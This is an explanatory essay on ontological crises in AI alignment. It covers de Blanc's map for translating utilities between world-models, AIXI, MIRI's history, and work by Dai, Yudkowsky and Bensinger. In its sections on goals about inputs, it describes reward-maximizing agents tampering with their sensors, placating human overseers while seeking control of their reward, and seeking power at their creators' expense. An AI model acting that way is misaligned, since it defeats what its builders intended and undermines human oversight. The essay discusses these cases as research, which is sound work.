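# Ontological crises, ontology identification and the later study of abstraction in AI alignment

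## Goals, world-models and what happens when the model changes

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal refers to things that no longer appear in its model of the world. Researchers at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began to treat it as a problem for the design of safe AI in 2011. They started from the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so the programmer can write the goal as a condition on the atoms in the room. The agent then learns quantum physics and adopts it because it predicts better. De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum worldview. The agent's new model may not refer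 to them at all, in which case the condition has nothing to apply to and the agent can no longer tell good states of the world from bad ones.

A human physicist in the same position would keep heating the room. The difficulty is describing what the physicist is doing with enough precision for a program to do it too.

De Blanc defines an *agent* as any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. A *utility function* expresses the goal by assigning a number to each possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. For an agent that heats a room, the function could be as simple as 1 for every state in which the room is at 20 degrees and 0 for every other state. Since an agent rarely knows what an action will bring about, it compares actions by *expected utility*, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.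 If switching on the heater brings the room to 20 degrees with probability 0.9, and opening the window does so with probability 0.2, the actions have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.2, so the agent switches on the heater.

The probabilities come from the agent's *world-model*, which is whatever it uses to predict its observations and the effects of its actions. The *ontology* of a world-model is the set of entities, states and variables it uses to describe the world. De Blanc uses the two terms almost interchangeably, but they differ. An agent that learns that its heater often fails changes its predictions but not its ontology, and its goal stays as clear as before. Problems arise when the model's set of states changes, because the utility function takes those states as its input.

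Some variables in a model are *observables*, which the agent measures with its sensors, such as a thermometer reading. Others are *latent variables*, which the agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a die with an unknown bias. The rolls are observables, and the bias is a latent variable that explains the pattern in them. The temperature of a gas is another of the paper's examples. Atoms are also latent variables in the heating agent's model. Two models can make the same predictions about every observable and still have different latent variables, a point Wentworth and Lorell take from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. So even an agent with perfect predictions would not learn from them alone which part of its new model, if any, corresponds to the atoms in its old one.

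De Blanc argues that an agent forbidden to change its ontology would not be very powerful. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a report for MIRI, adds that reality looked Newtonian to the scientists of earlier centuries, and that an AI meant to surpass its programmers' knowledge should not have to presuppose their physics. But programmers can assign utilities by hand only to states they understand, so they can do this for an ontology they designed but perhaps not for one the agent learned from experience.

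### Two measures from information theory

Carrying a goal from one model to another requires a measure of how closely the models agree. The papers on the subject use two standard quantities for this.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a variable is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p, in bits. If a thermometer shows only "in range" or "out of range" and the two are equally likely, the entropy of its reading is 1 bit. The entropy falls to about 0.47 bits if "in range" has probability 0.9, and to 0 if "in range" is certain. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains in one variable once the value of another is known. When it is 0, the second variable determines the first. Wentworth and Lorell use small conditional entropy to express that one agent's latent variable is *approximately* a function of another's.

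*Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how poorly one probability distribution, Q, approximates another, P. It is the sum of p log₂(p/q) over the outcomes, where p and q are an outcome's probabilities under P and Q. Suppose the two readings are equally likely, but a model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. Exchanging P and Q gives about 0.53 bits, so the order matters and the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is 0 only when the two distributions are the same, and infinite if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under P.

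### Goals about inputs

A programmer can avoid the crisis by defining the agent's utility function in terms of the signals it receives from its sensors, because the signals they can send stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about atoms. De Blanc notes that AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works like this.

AIXI is based on Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In Soares's account, an environment sends the agent one bit per turn, and the agent has to predict the next bit. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the bits. A program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^−ℓ, so each additional bit halves the weight. After every observation, the agent discards the programs whose output contradicts it and predicts the next bit according to the weights of those that remain.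 If only two programs were left, one of 10 bits that prints a 1 next and one of 13 bits that prints a 0, their weights would be in the ratio 8 to 1, and the agent would expect a 1 with probability 8/9. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) traces the rule of keeping every consistent hypothesis to Epicurus and the preference for simple ones to William of Ockham. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the predictions converge to the true probabilities in any computable environment. No computer can carry out the full procedure, but it serves as an ideal to compare practical methods against.

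In 2000 Hutter added actions and rewards. The agent now sends out an action *a* at each step and receives an observation *o* together with a number *r*, the reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write AIXI's choice at step *k* as follows, where *m* is the last step that it plans for:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

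The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs *q* that, given this sequence of actions, would produce this sequence of observations and rewards on a fixed universal computer *U*. The bracket adds up the rewards from now to the end. The alternating sums and maxima work back from the final step to the present one, averaging over possible observations and rewards and assuming that the agent will pick its best action each time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that the agent is *optimal* only in the sense that no other agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though some other agent may do better in a particular environment.

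The formula has no terms for atoms or rooms. Suppose AIXI gets the heating job, with a reward of 1 whenever the thermometer shows 20 degrees. If it discovers quantum physics, it only shifts weight from some programs to others. Every program outputs a value of *r*, whatever physics it contains, so the agent can score each one exactly as before.

But AIXI now pursues the thermometer reading. If it can hold the thermometer in a bath of water at 20 degrees, it no longer needs the heater. In Soares's version, an agent gets its reward when its camera shows smiling human faces. A capable agent would very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. De Blanc had already called any reward signal "only a proxy" for the changes in the world that the builders want.

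*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the point in symbols. Let *u(s)* be the true utility of the state *s*, and let *d* be the function that converts this into the reward *r* the agent receives, so that *r = d(u(s))*. As long as the sensor works, *d* returns *u(s)* unchanged, and an agent that maximizes *r* also maximizes *u*. However, *d* is part of the state of the world, which the agent's actions change. An action that jams the sensor at 1 makes *r* equal to 1 whatever *u(s)* is. This is called wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

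Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued in 2011 that a reward-maximizing agent would tamper with its own inputs if it could, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) restates their argument. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its inputs. The agent gets a reward of 1 at every step with the box and a lower average, say 0.8, without it. It does not know at first whether there is a box, but it can become arbitrarily confident by exploring. Once it puts the probability of a box above 0.8, trying to use the box has the higher expected reward, even if a failed attempt would earn nothing. Ring and Orseau also found that an agent whose goal is to gain knowledge will not consistently choose the box. So not every goal about inputs has this flaw, though a goal of gaining knowledge is little help to someone who wants the agent to keep a room warm.

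Soares doubts that human supervision would solve the problem for long. People could penalize the agent whenever they caught it tampering, but once its leading hypotheses all implied that people controlled the reward, a capable enough agent would placate them while it looked for a way to take control itself. He cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. The experiment is good evidence that a search for a high score can find solutions its designers never considered, but it provides no evidence that an agent would placate people while waiting to take control. That part of the argument assumes that the agent maximizes its long-run reward using an accurate model of its situation, and it applies to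 a real system only as far as that assumption does.

Hutter has come to share some of this concern. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they gave it. They extend AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, which assign a value to the whole history of the agent's actions and inputs, so the designer no longer needs a reward signal. But utility still cannot depend directly on the room's temperature, because two situations that produce the same history receive the same utility, even if the room is warm in one and freezing in the other.

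A designer who cares about the room therefore has to state the goal in terms of the agent's world-model, so a change to that model can again cause an ontological crisis.

### MIRI and the research on abstraction

Much of the early work on this problem came from one small organization, the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had concluded that aligning such an AI with human values was a serious problem, and most of the institute's research turned to that. The institute became MIRI in 2013 and, by its own account, worked on foundational mathematical problems until 2018. By 2020 its leaders doubted that this research would produce results in time. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as the new top priority. That June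 the Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, left to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic about such work yielding significant results soon enough. At the end of 2025 MIRI (2025) still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should define and choose the best action, was a main subject of the foundational work. Choosing is simpler for AIXI, which stands outside its environment and can feed any action into any program. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, and it may be able to predict its own choice. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the resulting problem with an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the five, then taking the ten has probability zero, and the usual formula for the expected utility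 of taking the ten divides zero by zero. An agent that instead searches for proofs about the consequences of its actions can prove that taking the ten is worth nothing to it, and so take the five. MIRI's researchers also studied agents that face copies of themselves, and asked whether such an agent should choose as if it controlled the copies too.

Demski and Garrabrant grouped decision theory and ontological crises under *embedded agency*, the study of agents that are part of their environment and smaller than it. They listed ontological crises under world-models, alongside naturalized induction, the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner and carries out its computations.

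The research on abstraction began in 2019 with John Wentworth, who did not work at MIRI. Abstraction, in his sense, means discarding information about a system while keeping enough to answer some class of questions about it. For example, someone who knows only the number of particles in a gas and their average energy can predict its pressure. Wentworth described the aim of his series of posts *Abstraction 2020* as "a theory of abstraction suitable for embedded agency", borrowing the term "embedded agency" from MIRI. In a 2025 paper, he and David Lorell ask, among other things, when the concepts of one scientific theory are guaranteed to carry over to the next. The answer would have been useful to the heating agent. But the two agents in the paper's main theorem only make predictions. They have no utility functions and no actions to choose between, so the theorem leaves out both the goal that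 the crisis put in doubt and the choices that MIRI's decision theory was about. This leaves open whether the later work continued the old problem or replaced it with a different one.

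## 2011: the first formal treatment of an ontological crisis

De Blanc gave the old problem its first precise form in a 2011 paper. He proposes that a programmer write down an ontology simple enough to understand, assign utilities to its states by hand, and use a fixed procedure to translate those utilities into any other ontology the agent may adopt. The agent could even start with a probability distribution over many ontologies, and the procedure would translate its goal into each one before anyone switched the agent on. To develop the procedure, he considers an agent with only two ontologies. The programmer stated the goal in the old ontology, O₀, and the agent now believes a new one, O₁, is more accurate.

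### The map from new states to old ones

Both ontologies are *finite state models*. Such a model has a finite number of states, which are hidden from the agent. At each time step the agent acts, the model enters a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor signal that depends only on the model's current state. Both the change of state and the signal can involve chance.

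A model with *n* states needs an *n* × *n* *transition matrix* T for each action. Each column of T corresponds to a current state and lists the probability of each possible next state. The model also needs one *output matrix* A, with a column for each state and a row for each signal. A model with four states, two actions and three signals therefore consists of two 4 × 4 matrices and one 3 × 4 matrix. De Blanc treats the actions and signals as fixed properties of the agent's body, so the two models share them even though their states differ.

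The utility function U is defined only on the old states, so de Blanc looks for a function φ from new states to old ones. Each new state gets the utility of the old state that φ returns, which makes the translated utility function U∘φ. Later translation methods share this form.

φ is *stochastic*: for each new state it gives a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then an average. If φ sends it with probability 0.7 to an old state worth 1, and with probability 0.3 to one worth 0, its utility is 0.7. Written as a matrix, φ has a row for each old state and a column for each new one.

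De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming their states makes no difference. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for the names of their states, φ should match each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to doing this. He concedes that the isomorphic case looks irrelevant, since an agent would have no reason to switch between identical models, but it is a special case of the requirement for similar ones. He expects the models to be similar because both describe the same reality and so should resemble it and each other. This is a large assumption, because φ has to match the models' latent variables, which can differ even when the models make the same predictions.

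### The criterion

De Blanc adds a second stochastic map, from old states to new ones, to measure how close φ is to an isomorphism. He calls it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse. He then borrows *bisimulation* from computer science, where it means that two systems can simulate each other.

To predict the effect of an action in a new state using only the old model, the agent can translate the state with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, this gives nearly the same answer as the new transition matrix, so φ⁻¹T₀φ should be close to T₁ for every action. Likewise, φT₁φ⁻¹ should be close to T₀. Both models have the same signals, so signals need no translation back, and A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.

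De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, added up over the columns. In each comparison he treats the model's own matrix as the true distribution and the translated one as the approximation. Writing *x* for the action and D for the divergence, the quantity to minimize is:

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

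The formula printed in de Blanc's paper has different sensor terms. It compares A₁ with φ⁻¹A₀φ and A₀ with φA₁φ⁻¹, but these products are not defined in general. In his example, φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀ has three rows, so φ⁻¹A₀ is undefined. The version above follows his description in the text. His program must have used something like it, since it produced an answer.

### Four cells become five

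The example is an agent in a corridor that it believes to have four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for the fourth cell and 0 for the others. The table below puts the matrix for moving right above the output matrix, A₀, with a column for each cell the agent may be in:

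| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right, reach cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move right, reach cell 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move right, reach cell 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move right, reach cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Signal "left end" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal "neither end" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Signal "right end" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 1 in the fourth row of the column for cell 3 means that moving right from cell 3 leads to cell 4. The two middle columns of A₀ are the same because the two inner cells look alike to the agent.

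The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks the agent should still go to the right end. He would also accept, though less readily, the cell next to the right end, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

No map fits perfectly. Three moves to the right take the agent from one end of the old corridor to the other, but in the new one they leave it a cell short. De Blanc therefore searched for the best imperfect map by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The search can get stuck where no small change helps, and his program stopped at several different solutions. The best of ten runs gave these two matrices, first φ and then φ⁻¹:

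| φ | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

| φ⁻¹ | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New cell 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
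| New cell 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

φ matches the ends with the ends, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It splits the new middle cell almost equally between the two old inner cells. The translated utilities are the bottom row of φ, which is 1 for the right end and 0 everywhere else, so the agent goes where de Blanc thought it should.

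He also observes that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to an identity matrix, so translating there and back nearly recovers the original information. This is reasonable for φφ⁻¹, whose diagonal entries are 1, 0.851, 0.856 and 1. (The entry printed as 0.137 should be 0.001, because its column otherwise adds up to 1.136 instead of 1.) It is generous for φ⁻¹φ, where the diagonal entry for the middle cell is only 0.276. An agent that translates "I am in the middle cell" into the old ontology and back is more likely to end up with the second cell (0.360) or the fourth (0.355) than with the middle one. Some loss is unavoidable when five states have to pass through four. The diagonal of φ⁻¹φ would add up to 5 if nothing were lost, but with four old states it can add up to at most 4, and here it adds up to about 3.71.

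The loss also affects predictions. If the agent moves left from the middle cell, it reaches the second cell with certainty. The old model, used with both translations, gives that outcome a probability of only about 0.35 and gives the left end a probability of 0.51.

### A goal of standing in the second cell

De Blanc tries only the goal of standing at the right end, but φ doesn't depend on the goal, so the same matrix translates any other goal. If the programmer had wanted the agent to stand in the second cell from the left, the translated utilities would be the second row of φ: 1 for the new second cell, 0.503 for the middle cell and 0 for the rest.

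The extra 0.003 is an artifact of the search. The corridor is symmetrical, so neither model ties the middle cell more closely to one of the old inner cells than to the other. A symmetrical pair of maps has a lower total divergence than the printed pair, about 9.80 bits compared with about 9.93. In the symmetrical pair, φ splits the middle cell exactly in half, and φ⁻¹ sends each old inner cell to the middle with probability 0.29 and to the matching cell on its own side with probability 0.71.

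The half comes from the choice of measure, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite if the translated model rules out something that happens. Suppose φ sent the middle cell entirely to the old second cell. The old model would then predict that moving left leads to the left end, but the agent arrives in the new second cell. As long as the ends map only to the ends, the translated model would give that outcome a probability of zero. Sending the middle cell entirely to the old third cell fails in the same way for a move to the right. To keep both divergences finite, the search has to split the middle cell, and by symmetry the split is even.

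Another reasonable measure is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. With that measure, if the old inner cells map to the new second and fourth cells, every split of the middle cell gives the same total, 8, so the middle cell could have any utility from 0 to 1. The total is also 8 if the maps match the first three cells of each corridor one to one, pair the two right ends, and also send the new fourth cell to the old right end. For the original goal, that would make the cell next to the right end worth as much as the right end itself. The choice of measure therefore affects what the agent values, even in a corridor of five cells. In the thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the paper does not explain.

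The translated utilities also change what the agent does. The agent has to move at every step unless it is against a wall, so it can't stay in the second cell and can at best step out and come back. In the old corridor, its utility averaged 0.5 per step whether it stepped out to the left or to the right, so it had no reason to prefer either. With the translated utilities, it averages about 0.75 by going back and forth between the second cell and the middle, but still only 0.5 if it uses the left end. It therefore now prefers to step toward the middle, although that preference was not part of its goal.

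The uncertainty is about what the programmer meant by "the second cell". The agent knows exactly where it is, and no observation could settle whether the new middle cell is "really" the old second cell or the old third, so the middle cell's value of 0.5 can't be defended as an expected utility over those two possibilities. If the programmer meant one step from the left wall, the middle cell should be worth 0. If the programmer meant a stretch of floor, and the five cells cover the same length as the four did, that stretch runs from 25% to 50% of the way along. The new middle cell runs from 40% to 60%, so half of it lies in the stretch and 0.5 is a sensible value. The new second cell runs from 20% to 40%, so only three quarters of it lies in the stretch, and on this reading φ is wrong to give it a full 1.

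So the 0.503 is an artefact, though it happens to be close to a sensible answer on one reading of the goal. Nothing in the two models distinguishes the readings, and U∘φ does not distinguish a state that is half as good from a state whose value is in doubt. *Reward splintering for AI design* later proposed that an AI check with people when its preferences extend to a new model in several ways, and take a conservative mix of the possibilities once people could no longer guide it.

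The right end avoids these difficulties because only that cell produces the right-end signal. The sensor terms alone are enough to match it with the old right end, and the programmer could have originally defined the goal by that signal. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) complains that discussions of the subject usually choose examples in which it is fairly obvious what people would want. The corridor is such an example, at least with its original goal.

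### What a structural match leaves out

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it works only for a certain class of ontologies and is computationally intractable for large ones. He leaves it to others to extend the method to continuous models, to models with time steps of different lengths, and to agents whose sensors or motors change. He also questions the separation between uncertainty about which model is correct and uncertainty about the state of the world within a model. A programmer might instead write a single model, give utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalize to the others.

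De Blanc doesn't discuss why a match in structure should preserve what the programmer valued. Suppose the new ontology includes one state in which the agent is really at the right end and another in which it is facing a screen that shows the right end. Both always produce the right-end signal. For each state, the sensor term is smallest when φ maps it to the old right end, which would give it a utility of 1. If the two states also respond to every action in the same way, the agent can't tell them apart from its experience. De Blanc wanted goals about the world because an agent may manipulate a reward signal, but this agent could satisfy its translated goal by facing the screen.

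Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study exact bisimulation for a more general class of models with actions and outputs, aiming to build more efficient simulations for testing AI agents. They merge states that behave in the same way, which leaves a smaller simulation that no agent, however capable, can tell from the original. This is useful for testing, but a goal may depend on a difference between merged states that never shows up in the agent's observations. Rosas and colleagues also point out that looser rules for merging states distort the relation between actions and outcomes, as φ does when it predicts that a move left from the middle cell will probably lead to the left end.

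Symmetry also causes trouble. In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained agents to imitate an expert with a different body. Their method compares only the distances between situations, measured separately for the expert and for the learner. They proved that when the two domains have the same structure, the method finds the best behaviour "only up to isometries", which are changes such as rotations and reflections that preserve all distances. The learner may therefore learn a mirror image of the right behaviour, and the researchers ran the method with different random seeds to find a version that worked. According to the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), other methods can use pairs of corresponding points as anchors if some are already known.

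The two models of the corridor share the same actions and signals. "Left" therefore means the same thing in both, which rules out a map that swaps left and right. If the agent also received new sensors and motors, with no record of how they corresponded to the old ones, that map would fit as well as the correct one, and the agent might go to the wrong end. De Blanc lists new sensors and motors among the possible extensions, but his method requires the sensors and motors to stay the same.

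### Related methods and later work

A similar map already existed in research on reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. In *Transfer via Soft Homomorphisms*, Sorg and Singh (2009) wanted an agent to reuse what it had learned in one task when it started another. Their *soft homomorphism* gives the probability that each state of the new task corresponds to each state of the old one, as φ does. De Blanc doesn't cite their paper; his only reference is to one by Hutter on AIXI.

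Sorg and Singh require that translating a state and then acting give the same result as acting and then translating. In de Blanc's notation, this condition is T₀φ = φT₁ for every action. It needs no second map, and its equations are linear in φ. If an exact soft homomorphism exists, their algorithm is guaranteed to find one in time polynomial in the size of the tasks. De Blanc's criterion multiplies φ and φ⁻¹ together and has no such guarantee.

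They also prove that if a soft map satisfies their conditions exactly, the agent never underestimates the value of an action and overestimates it by at most K/(1 − γ). Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later, and K is small when each new state corresponds almost entirely to one old state. Errors arise only when a new state corresponds to old states with different best actions. The corridor doesn't satisfy the conditions exactly, so this limit doesn't apply to it, but its two goals differ in the same way. If the goal is to stand at the right end, the agent should move right from either of the old inner cells, so splitting the middle cell between them does no harm. If the goal is to stand in the second cell, the agent should move left from the old third cell but can move in either direction from the old second cell.

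However, Sorg and Singh also require the reward in each new state to equal the average reward of the old states it corresponds to, a condition de Blanc's agent could not use. Their agent can check this because the new task comes with its own rewards. An agent in an ontological crisis has no utilities for its new states, since those are what it is trying to find. Without the condition on rewards, the map depends only on how the states behave and does not reflect what the goal was for. Research on such maps has continued, and *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) mentions several extensions, including soft maps between related tasks. These extensions address the transfer of skills between tasks that already have rewards.

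No published test seems to have applied de Blanc's criterion to anything larger than the corridor. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, credits him as the first to define the problem and describes the later literature as small and superficial. Pärnpuu argues that the problem is several problems of unequal difficulty. In some cases the new model describes the same things in more or less detail, as when subatomic theory replaces atomic theory. In others the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. The agent may also learn that its goal had no basis, like someone who sets out to find a sister and then discovers that he has none. De Blanc's method cannot indicate this last kind of failure, because every column of φ has to add up to 1. Every new state must therefore correspond to old ones, and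 the agent always receives a utility function.

A LessWrong reader in the 2011 thread thought that choosing and upgrading ontologies raised so many hard philosophical questions that searching for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". De Blanc recommended studying how people reinterpret their values when their understanding of the world changes.

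## 2012 to 2014: crises in human values and agents that model themselves

Wei Dai argued in the LessWrong post *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) that people have mostly avoided the reinterpretation of values that de Blanc wanted researchers to study.

His example is a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world-model treats everyday objects, people and pets as basic things, and its utility function takes them as inputs. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function now receives particles instead of coins, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

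Dai thinks human values are in a similar position. People's everyday models contain three basic kinds of thing, oneself, other people and inanimate matter, and none of these is basic in physics. In the everyday model, pain is a property of a person, and someone can be selfish by treating the object labelled "self" differently from the others. To be selfish, an AI whose model consisted of particles would first need a detailed description of which particles it was made of.

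To face the crisis fully, people would have to replace their everyday model with physics and translate their values at the same time, and Dai says we have little idea how to do that. Instead, people keep the old model and values, and consult physics only for particular problems. An engineer can use quantum mechanics to design a transistor without deciding which movements of particles amount to pain. Dai considers this clever, but he doubts that it would work in a future where people have huge numbers of copies or merge into group minds. He also rejects loss of religious faith as an example of a crisis that people have survived, because someone who stops believing in gods still has selves, other people and matter in their model.

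An acceptable translation may not exist, because evolution put the everyday model together piecemeal and many people would reject a translation that looked arbitrary. Dai therefore thinks nihilism deserves more serious consideration than it usually gets. More hopefully, he suggests that a general algorithm could take an agent from any ontology to any other. De Blanc had tried to write such an algorithm for finite models.

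One reader of the post remarked that learning about atoms had never made it difficult to eat an apple. Another thought that a translation already exists, because perception turns the world into a mental picture and a second process turns that picture into a judgement of value. Together they make a function from the physical world to values. This function has the same form as de Blanc's U∘φ, with human perception in place of φ. But it has the same flaw as goals about sensor readings, because it gives a high value to any situation that produces a pleasing picture, including one in which the person is looking at a convincing fake.

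### Rescuing the utility function

Yudkowsky later defended a more optimistic view in *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the website Arbital. His rule is that if something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should by default value that something else in the same way.

Yudkowsky imagines that people value warmth for its own sake and then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Because picturing moving particles gives them no warm feeling, they might conclude in despair that heat does not exist. He answers that warm water is as warm as ever, and that physics has shown what heat consists of. The idea that only a basic, indivisible heat could be worth anything is a separate claim about value, which nobody has to accept.

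His argument is meant for someone who is still confused, and it appeals to that person's sense that caring about nothing would be a strange way to end the confusion. It is a reasonable answer to nihilism for anyone who shares that intuition. He does not accuse people who despair of being inconsistent. An agent that has stopped caring about heat is coherent, and so is one that cares about particle motion as it used to care about heat, and neither has any reason to adopt the other's values.

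It is much less useful as a method of translation. In the heat example, physicists have already found which particle motion corresponds to heat, and the rule is to transfer the value placed on heat to that motion. In de Blanc's notation, Yudkowsky gives a reason to adopt U∘φ once φ is known, but no way to find φ. He admits that translation would be harder if people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as a single thing, because it would then be unclear which physical things should inherit the value.

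Another of Yudkowsky's examples counts against de Blanc's search for the closest match. Suppose someone believes that heat is a fluid called caloric, and comes to value that fluid. When science shows that caloric doesn't exist, the closest thing to it in the new physics might be electricity. Yudkowsky would instead go back to how the person felt about warmth before adopting the theory, and attach that feeling to particle motion. An agent can do this only if it knows how it acquired its values, but de Blanc's φ depends only on the two models.

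Returning to the original feeling isn't always right either. A believer in private property may learn that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could keep her theory and apply it to atoms, or start again from her feelings about ownership and reward. Yudkowsky lists three possible rules: keep explicit moral theories unless they must be stretched enormously, distrust theories that rest on fragile reasoning, or keep only the original intuitions. He gives arguments on several sides and does not choose among the rules.

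Yudkowsky comes closest to offering a test when he asks what people would value if they had grown up knowing the truth. That question is easy to answer for heat but not for Dai's hardest cases, since nobody has grown up in a world where a person can have a million copies. His rule is to keep valuing persons, which does not settle whether the copies count once or a million times.

### An agent outside its own model

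The other extension concerned the agent itself. In December 2013 Rob Bensinger began a series of LessWrong posts about *naturalized induction*, which is learning about a world that contains the learner. The posts drew heavily on Yudkowsky's ideas. Bensinger calls an agent *Cartesian* if it models its reasoning as separate from the physical world. AIXI is Cartesian because only actions and inputs pass between it and its environment.

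Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, gives an example with two machines. Alice is the agent and Everett is the rest of the world. In each round Alice sends a 0 or a 1, and Everett sends one back. Alice starts with four hypotheses, each with probability 0.25:

| Hypothesis about Everett | Reply if Alice sends 0 | Reply if Alice sends 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always sends 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always sends 1 | 1 | 1 |
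| Copies Alice | 0 | 1 |
| Does the opposite | 1 | 0 |

Alice's goal is to receive 1s. Suppose it sends a 1 and receives a 0. Only the first and last hypotheses remain, with probability 0.5 each. Sending another 1 would certainly bring a 0, while sending a 0 has an even chance of bringing a 1, so Alice sends a 0. If Everett's real response to a 0 is to drop an anvil on Alice, then Alice has assigned an expected utility of 0.5 to an action that destroys it.

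The calculation was correct, but every cell of the table contains a reply, so no hypothesis allows for Alice to never receive anything again. AIXI considers all computer programs instead of the four rows, but its formula counts only programs that supply an input at every step it plans for. De Blanc's corridor agent has the same limitation, because each column of its output matrix adds up to 1, so every state produces a signal.

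AIXI can't represent its own alteration either. Suppose that a 0 causes Everett to rewrite Alice's program so that it seeks 0s. A hypothesis can specify only what Alice will receive. AIXI's formula calculates what Alice will send by taking maxima, as if the agent will keep choosing the best action by its present standard. Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) that even if AIXI had a sensor that showed it every transistor in its own computer, it would still plan as if damage to the computer could not affect its reasoning.

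### Attempts to repair AIXI

One repair is to include programs that halt. Bensinger's *Solomonoff Cartesianism* (2014) objects that an instruction to halt adds bits to a program, and that the agent has never observed anything to justify them. If the instruction takes 10 bits, a program that halts when the anvil lands has 1/1024 the weight of an otherwise identical program that keeps going.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, qualified this criticism by showing that AIXI can represent an end to its inputs. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next input add up to less than 1. They interpreted the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die, and proved that such an agent behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. An agent that knows its environment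 avoids certain death if rewards run from 0 to 1, but seeks death if all rewards are negative.

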